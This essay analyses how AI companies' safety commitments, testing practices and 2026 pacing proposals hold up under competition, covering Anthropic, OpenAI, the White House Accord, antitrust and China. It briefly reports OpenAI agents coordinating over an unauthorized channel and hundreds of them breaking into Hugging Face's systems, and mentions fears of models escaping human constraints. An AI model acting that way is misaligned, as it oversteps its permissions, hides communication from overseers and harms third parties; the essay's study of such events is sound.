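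Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on November 10, 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model did not meet it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had seen the company's private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the threshold by July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed it by then.

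In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under those rules, reaching a threshold like this one could have forced it to stop. Under the new rules, it probably has no duty to delay while comparable rivals are a few months behind and their safeguards are hard to judge. Anthropic also defines the threshold, measures its own progress and decides when it has crossed. It last changed the definition on July 8, 2026, a week before the date METR examined. The company had a substantive reason for the change, and the timing doesn't show that it was trying to avoid crossing the threshold, but an independent body would be easier to trust with these decisions.

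### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Nathan Calvin, who works for the AI policy group Encode, included version 3.0 in a list of Anthropic's failings, saying it abandons the commitment to slow down or stop alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, describes Amodei's reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei listed costly choices the company had made, including strict filters on biology questions, support for export controls and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. The list is a fair defense of Anthropic's character, but it doesn't address Calvin's complaint about the commitment.

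Anthropic argues more directly that keeping the promise would have done no good. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time in February 2026 that stopping model training while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone. Anthropic also says it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that they were easy to reach, but that this would have been less honest.

Anthropic had always said that the policy would change, and it followed its own procedure for changing it, so in that sense it didn't break the rules. But in 2023 it had considered and rejected the argument based on rivals' behavior, and by 2026 it accepted much of it. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company most, because that is when staff, rivals and governments most need to know what it will do. Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had to pause, so nobody found out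 whether the company would have kept it.

A weaker promise can still lead to action. The new policy requires Anthropic to publish nonbinding safety goals. One was to find ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic judged its own success, but it used a comparison it had set out in advance.

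### Escape clauses elsewhere

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has had a similar clause since April 2025, which lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It says it would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks.

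If two companies both promise to stay more protective than any careless rival, neither can start a race to the bottom against the other. But a third company without such a promise could still lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own level. OpenAI itself would also decide whether the clause's conditions were met, and it would be hard to judge that impartially while losing customers to a rival. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may not survive in this form.

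Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted some protections might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Meta's framework, published the same month, counted a model as critically dangerous only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a rival's equally dangerous model could lower the rating of Meta's. The exceptions spread much as the safety policies had. Anthropic added its exception in a footnote in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI added theirs within six months. The companies may have copied one another or reached the same conclusion separately, but if copying can raise standards, it can probably also spread exceptions to them.

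### Testing times and late reports

Written policies matter less if companies don't have time to carry them out. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. OpenAI had spent about six months testing GPT-4, and one tester told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. Shortly after such reports, OpenAI released a new framework that relied on automated tests supplemented by deeper reviews, according to The Decoder.

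Automation could justify shorter tests, but it would have to speed up testing a great deal. Suppose testers have a 10 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw in each week of work. Over 26 weeks, they have a 94 per cent chance of finding it. If automation lets them do three weeks' work in one, a one-week test still gives them only a 27 per cent chance. Automated tests may also be worst at finding the flaws that take longest to find, because somebody has to know what to look for before automating the search.

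Several safety reports also came late or not at all in 2025:

- Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published its first safety documentation about three weeks later. Google described the early release as experimental.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a report on it in August.

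Competition is a plausible cause of the delays, since each company was trying to keep up with the others' releases. But a company might also have published late because it was disorganized, or because nobody penalized lateness. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation.

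The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on safety. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies received a D or D−. None scored better than a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing a global catastrophe. The grades are a rough guide, because the institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI and the index partly rewards companies for publishing documents. Still, competition had not forced every company down to the same standard. The highest-graded companies were also among the most commercially successful. Customers may have rewarded their safety, or success may have given them more money to spend on it.

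### Caution that cost something

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at breaking into software. It wanted them to fix their systems before such abilities became common. In June it put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic therefore gave up about two months of wider sales of its best system.

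Anthropic may have had other motives, such as publicity, or fear of the blame if criminals used the model. Mowshowitz reports Amodei's remark that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each choice on his list, and thinks that circumstances forced several of those choices. Anthropic was also well ahead at the time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, so Anthropic could wait two months without losing its lead. The episode therefore provides little evidence about what Anthropic would do if a rival were only a week behind.

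OpenAI had its own reasons for caution that August. It reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that early tests suggested another, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI suspended one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold.

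Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing power needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. If all of OpenAI's work needed this much extra, and its computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes for AI companies, the monitoring would set OpenAI back by about seven weeks. OpenAI was reacting to what its own models had done, so better knowledge of the danger explains these decisions more simply than a contest over safety does. Still, OpenAI did not carry on as before, so competition does not always override such knowledge.

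In November Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It also paused general releases of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If the gap is three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of it. None of the commitments in the appendix seems to have required this.

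Anthropic also adopted a waiting period of 14 days before a new frontier model can help improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much further Anthropic would go if its rivals had to do the same, although it may also reflect a wish to try a short wait first. Meanwhile, NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

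### Whether safety leads rivals upward

Amodei accepts that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but he believes a company can also start a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he gives recruitment as an example. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says he sometimes sees similar effects with customers and the media.

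Amodei's account is believable because top AI researchers are scarce, but it is an anecdote from someone with an interest in the conclusion, and he doesn't count how many practices spread. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may name a practice partly because they know Anthropic wants people who fit its culture, which would mislead rivals about how much recruits care. If AI takes over more of the research, as Amodei expects, staff will also have less power to push companies toward safer practices.

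The best evidence that AI companies copy each other's safety commitments is the spread of safety policies. OpenAI published its first framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic counts this as a success. But Anthropic took the idea from outside researchers, including the group that became METR, and the British government was asking companies for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Google DeepMind's framework came out a few days before a second summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to produce one. Governments and researchers might have led companies to adopt the same policies without Anthropic's example, though perhaps later.

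Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic has to race toward superintelligence to lead the race to the top, which encourages others to do both. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff if even the safest company is not safe enough. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He argues that a leader has more influence over its rivals' standards, but he also says the strategy works to some extent for a company that is behind. That last claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's comment, included in Calvin's list, that "you can't do safety from second place".

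Nobody has measured how the danger an extra company adds to a race compares with the good influence it has on its rivals. In Gan's model, a third racing company makes a catastrophe much more likely, but the model leaves out any good influence that company might have. To justify its place in such a race, Anthropic would have to make its rivals much safer than they would otherwise be. Rivals can easily adopt a published filter or testing method, so those probably spread the most. Copying a long delay would set a rival back considerably, and a rival that doesn't copy it gains ground.

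### What the law adds

The *International AI Safety Report* counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. It noted that most such efforts remain voluntary and that there is limited evidence of how well they work in practice. Outsiders can therefore find out what companies have promised much more easily than whether the promises have made anyone safer.

Legal duties have begun to fill some of the gap, but they can also change what companies are willing to write down. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework to show how it meets Californian and European rules, and kept the internal practices that go beyond those rules in its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI 2026). Anthropic also has a separate document for California, and Calvin complains that it contains nothing binding about how the company uses its models internally. A company has good reason to promise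 less in a document that a court can enforce. An enforceable promise may still be worth more, since the company can't drop it merely because a competitor has caught up.

Amodei says voluntary commitments are not enough, because one company that ignores safety could endanger the public even if all the others were careful.

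## Whether rival AI developers can slow down together

A rule that bound every developer at once would deal with the one careless company. Over two days in September 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind) all backed slowing AI down and began calling for something like such a rule. Events since then are the closest thing so far to a test of whether rivals can leave a race they say they dislike, although less than three months have passed.

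In July, more than 1,300 people at American frontier AI companies had already signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, interpret the letter as a request for the option to slow down. They want the government to prepare that option now through policies that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated.

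### Amodei's three steps

In 2023 Amodei saw little sense in slowing AI, because nobody could have made good use of the extra time. He compares studying the dangers of those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought that researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

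Amodei had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR's investigation, summarized in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized channel and about 700 had joined the attack. Amodei feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

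*We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances unchecked. Their governments would have to help, because some of this coordination may be illegal.
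3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Amodei ranks possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Next is testing models for dangerous abilities before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder, and a general slowdown or pause would be hardest. He argues that a country would give up little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

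Evaluators might be enough for rivals to slow down together if they are in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma somebody would also have to penalize the companies the evaluators exposed.

### What the others agreed to

Altman said that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators the same access that employees have. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Hassabis called the direction correct and said the details needed work. Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) points out that no two of the four proposed the same thing.

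Hassabis had published a plan in July for an American standards body modeled on FINRA, which the securities industry funds to police its own brokers under federal supervision. Companies would give the body their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Testing would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of selling a model in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if it judged one necessary. Companies would have less power over these evaluators than over Amodei's, who would work inside the company that hired them, though an industry that pays for its own regulator may still influence it.

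By early December, the companies had gone different distances:

| Company | Response in September | Main steps toward pacing since then |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei proposed the three steps | Admitted evaluators, postponed its next model and adopted a 14-day wait before new models help build later ones |
| OpenAI | Altman agreed and promised evaluators | Proposed common limits and published a measure of its progress |
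| Google | Hassabis approved of the direction | Signed the White House Accord |
| xAI | Musk said Amodei was right | Signed the White House Accord |

Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's editorial control, so it is harder to silence than an ordinary contractor. But Mowshowitz reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully provided the access it promised, because even companies with nothing to hide about safety have trade secrets to protect. Evaluators who can't see the most valuable research may miss the work that is speeding up AI.

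### The White House Accord

President Trump was hostile to the idea at first. Two days after Amodei's essay he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press (September 2026). On September 29, however, he brought technology executives to the White House, where he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) sets out, the accord asks each company for four layers of protection:

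- controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, and that stop them from hacking into systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of AI development. It also doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. So a company could choose a lenient auditor and a test it expected to pass. Some large companies stayed out. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed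 his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that his adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, whereas Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". In Gan's model, an accord like this lowers the risk if the audits lead companies to do much more safety research. The accord did bring outside evaluation to companies like Meta and xAI, whose leaders had shown less interest in it.

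Trump's position has changed little since. In November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. That leaves voluntary agreement between companies as the quickest way to slow down, but antitrust law makes such agreement difficult.

### When an agreement to slow down looks like a cartel

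American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* relays Bloomberg's report that nobody knew whether antitrust enforcers would allow companies to coordinate their pace.

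On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Courts usually look for evidence of an actual agreement, and the law gives competitors considerable freedom to lobby for legislation together. But even a weak suit can make companies' lawyers wary of further meetings between rivals.

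Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, opposes a waiver for a different reason. He argues that if the technology matters as much as its makers say, a few companies with shared commercial interests should not write its rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

His view has some historical support. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. They settled the case without admitting it, but their agreement had apparently delayed a safeguard. Fifty years later the department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the federal government wanted, and dropped the matter within months. So enforcers may suspect an agreement between rivals even when it protects the public.

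AI companies could also profit from slowing down without making anyone safer. Each spends enormous sums on its next model mainly because the others do, so a pact to train fewer models would save them all money. At first, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the companies were using the extra time for safety research or simply saving money. Evaluators who could see what the companies did with the time would help to tell the difference.

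In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on cooperation between rival AI developers in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could specify which exchanges are legally safe, such as sharing the details of an accident, and which are not, such as agreeing on release dates.

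Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to slow down. He is right that each company can slow down by itself, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model two firms can keep a moderate pace without any agreement if each quickly sees what the other is doing. That is harder when rival companies keep their research secret. A law that sets the same limit for everyone avoids the antitrust problem, because companies that obey it aren't conspiring with each other.

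### A speed limit for AI that improves itself

On November 30 Amodei outlined such a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarizes its five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help build more powerful successors. Finally, they would have to meet set safety levels before advancing further.

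Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. A simple example shows what it can do. Suppose a company takes six months to build its next model, and each new model doubles the speed of its research once researchers can use it. During a waiting period, they carry on with the models they already have. Counting 14 days as half a month and 90 days as three, the models would be ready after this many months:

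| | First new model | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 6 | 9 | 10.5 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| 14-day wait | 6 | 9.3 | 11 | 12 | 12.6 |
| 90-day wait | 6 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 15 | 16.5 |

In the example, the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delays the fifth model by one month, and a 90-day wait delays it by about five months. Either rule has little effect while models take a long time to build and more effect as they arrive faster, as a safeguard against runaway progress should. But even with the 90-day wait, the time between models falls from six months to a month and a half, because the older models keep doing research. Real research wouldn't double in speed so regularly, since experiments need chips and time. Still, the example suggests why Amodei wants a qualified agency to be able to extend the wait, and why he adds the fifth principle.

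Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, told the proposal's critics and supporters that the regulator was its single point of failure. He said Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off (his reply appears in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). Mowshowitz worries instead that the rules would be too easy to satisfy, because a company could write a risk report that met the law's requirements but revealed little. He agrees with Amodei that complying with the new law should not protect a company from being sued, and that states should be free to go further.

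### OpenAI's measure of progress

Developers who agree on a common limit need a way to tell when a company has reached it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one on November 22. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reports that, under his proposal, developers would promise not to cross certain limits until they could better understand and monitor their models.

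Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text it hasn't seen. Researchers take the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next, and average the logarithms. With the sign reversed, this average is the log-perplexity, and lower is better:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>*N*</sub>)

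According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test, where lower is better, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw transformative abilities emerge in mathematics and hacking. If these scores are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token was 37 per cent for GPT-3.5, 40 per cent for GPT-4 and 45 per cent at a score of 0.8. Small gains in prediction went with very large gains in ability, and Pachocki says nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know which ones.

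The measure has serious faults as a basis for a speed limit. Scores depend on the text a company uses, and OpenAI's come from its own private code, so outsiders can't check them. The scores also miss improvements that companies make after the first stage of training. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, even though the later model could do far more. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of that progress. Pachocki accepts that developers would need other measurements too.

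On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI would leave these decisions to an agreement between laboratories, while Amodei would leave them to the law. Publishing the scores still put OpenAI at some disadvantage, since its competitors can now see roughly how fast it is moving.

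### Whether anything slowed

Anthropic has delayed its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). That month it also dropped plans to release Astra's successor, which had done worse on safety tests, according to Exame, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards.

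Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and Anthropic and OpenAI also released new models in November. Releases are a poor measure of the pace of development because a company may have trained a model long before it goes on sale. Postponing training in November might leave a company with fewer new models to sell the following spring. A company could also stop selling new models but still use them to speed up its own research.

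METR measures abilities more directly. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on November 20, METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models reached 27 hours.

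This shows that progress was still very fast, but it can't show whether anyone had slowed down. Suppose companies had slowed enough on the day of Amodei's first essay to lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 months to 5. A horizon that would otherwise have reached 27 hours by November 20 would have reached about 24. METR's estimates for individual models have usually been far too uncertain to detect a difference that small. Most of the models it tested had also been in development before September, so even this small effect would probably not have appeared yet.

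Altman says that pacing means going slower than the industry otherwise could, but nobody can observe how fast it would otherwise have gone. OpenAI's scores improved much faster in 2026, which it attributes mainly to earlier investment in research and computing power. Companies could therefore show restraint and still speed up. Stronger evidence of restraint would be a company holding back a finished model, or leaving chips idle, while a rival was close behind. OpenAI's September pause comes closest, though an alarming security failure had already given the company a separate reason to pause.

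### Chips, inspectors and copies

Some conditions favor an agreement. Only a few well-known companies build the most capable models. They need huge numbers of advanced chips, most of which are made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Large data centers use so much electricity that their owners can't easily hide them. A government that wanted to enforce a slowdown could start by counting chips, then send inspectors to check how they were being used.

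The second part is harder, because dangerous and harmless computing can look alike from the outside. Evaluators inside a company can question its engineers and read its records. An inspector from a rival state would need similar access to the other side's most valuable secrets, which neither the United States nor China seems likely to grant soon. They might accept weaker checks, such as devices that report how much computing a data center has done, but they would first have to trust the devices.

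Falling costs also weaken any limit based on chips. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given test score had been falling about 13-fold a year. If the whole fall came from needing fewer chips, work that takes 1,000 chips now would take 77 in a year and 6 in two. Cheaper chips and lower prices explain some of the fall, and the estimate is for using models, not training them. But a limit on computing power would still have to get steadily tighter to keep the same abilities out of reach, and would eventually have to cover machines that ordinary businesses own.

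Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are harder still to control. The best of them are Chinese and only some months behind the leading American models. A waiting period cannot bind someone who has already copied a model. Unless the makers of open-weight models joined in, a common rule among frontier companies could therefore give the world perhaps less than a year to prepare for a dangerous ability. That time would still be useful, since Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems during its delay, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

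### Spending the American lead

Amodei believes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the Americans worked at half speed while the Chinese continued at full speed, a 12-month lead would last 24 months. The Americans would make 12 months' worth of progress in that time, leaving 12 extra months for safety work. The same holds at any reduced speed, because each month gained shortens the lead by a month. On Amodei's estimate, a slowdown by American companies alone could therefore add six months to a year before China caught up, whereas he hopes for an extra year or two.

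The arithmetic is probably too pessimistic, because Chinese companies learn from American ones. If they train their models partly on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation, they would have less to copy if the leader slowed down. Mowshowitz thinks the United States is further ahead than Amodei does, and doubts that China would push the frontier far by itself after catching up. Amodei wants to protect the lead with export controls and measures against distillation and the theft of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures could gain time, but they also give China less reason to believe that Americans want to slow down for everybody's sake. Stafford and colleagues' warning about determined laggards applies here too.

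Supporters of the administration's approach believe any slowdown would help China. Rishi Sunak, a former British prime minister who advises Anthropic, accepts that there is a trade-off with staying ahead, but he wants the American and Chinese governments to talk frankly about avoiding a catastrophe (The Tribune, *Direction is correct*). In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline wouldn't slow AI development, though it might stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

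China's official press has started to describe the danger in similar terms. In November an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. If Chinese leaders believe this, the two countries may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. But a government can publish such warnings hoping its rival will slow down first, so an essay is much weaker evidence of their beliefs than an offer of inspections would be.

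### Whose interests pacing serves

Companies that want to slow down still have to satisfy investors. In the prospectus for its November stock market listing, Anthropic envisaged a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned that its technology could pose existential risks. OpenAI postponed its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", while reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic chose a 14-day wait, much shorter than Amodei recommends for everyone, and Global News attributes that choice partly to this kind of pressure.

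Anthropic's shares nevertheless rose about 10 per cent on the day it announced the delay to its next model. This suggests that investors didn't regard a six-week delay as a disaster, though they might respond very differently to a delay of a year. The rise can't show that they welcome caution, because prices move for many reasons and the shares had just fallen below their initial price.

Other critics think the companies want rules because the rules would protect them. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was using fear to obtain regulation that suited it. Le Pogam similarly complains that only rich companies could afford the lawyers to comply, which would keep newcomers out. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed in the danger. Both views could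 be right, because sincere executives may still find it easiest to support rules that hurt rivals more than their own company.

A more useful test of a proposed rule is how much it would restrict the company proposing it. A waiting period that applies only to the most capable models would restrict Anthropic and OpenAI before it restricted a startup, so it doesn't look like a barrier to newcomers. A licence that every developer needed would look more like one. A limit on the speed of development could also benefit whoever is ahead when it begins, by making it harder for a company in fourth place to overtake.

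Senator Bernie Sanders thinks pacing is too weak. He said someone racing toward a cliff should hit the brakes instead of easing off the gas. He wants the United States and China to negotiate a pause, and he and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligence. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country, since objections to stopping alone don't apply to such a pause.

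A ban on superintelligence would need the same inspections as a limit on the pace of AI development, but it would need more trust, because a country that secretly broke the ban would be the only one with superintelligence. Under a pace limit, both sides would still have advancing AI, so each would gain less by cheating. But if safety research can't keep up even with the slower pace, both sides could obey the limit and still build something they can't control.
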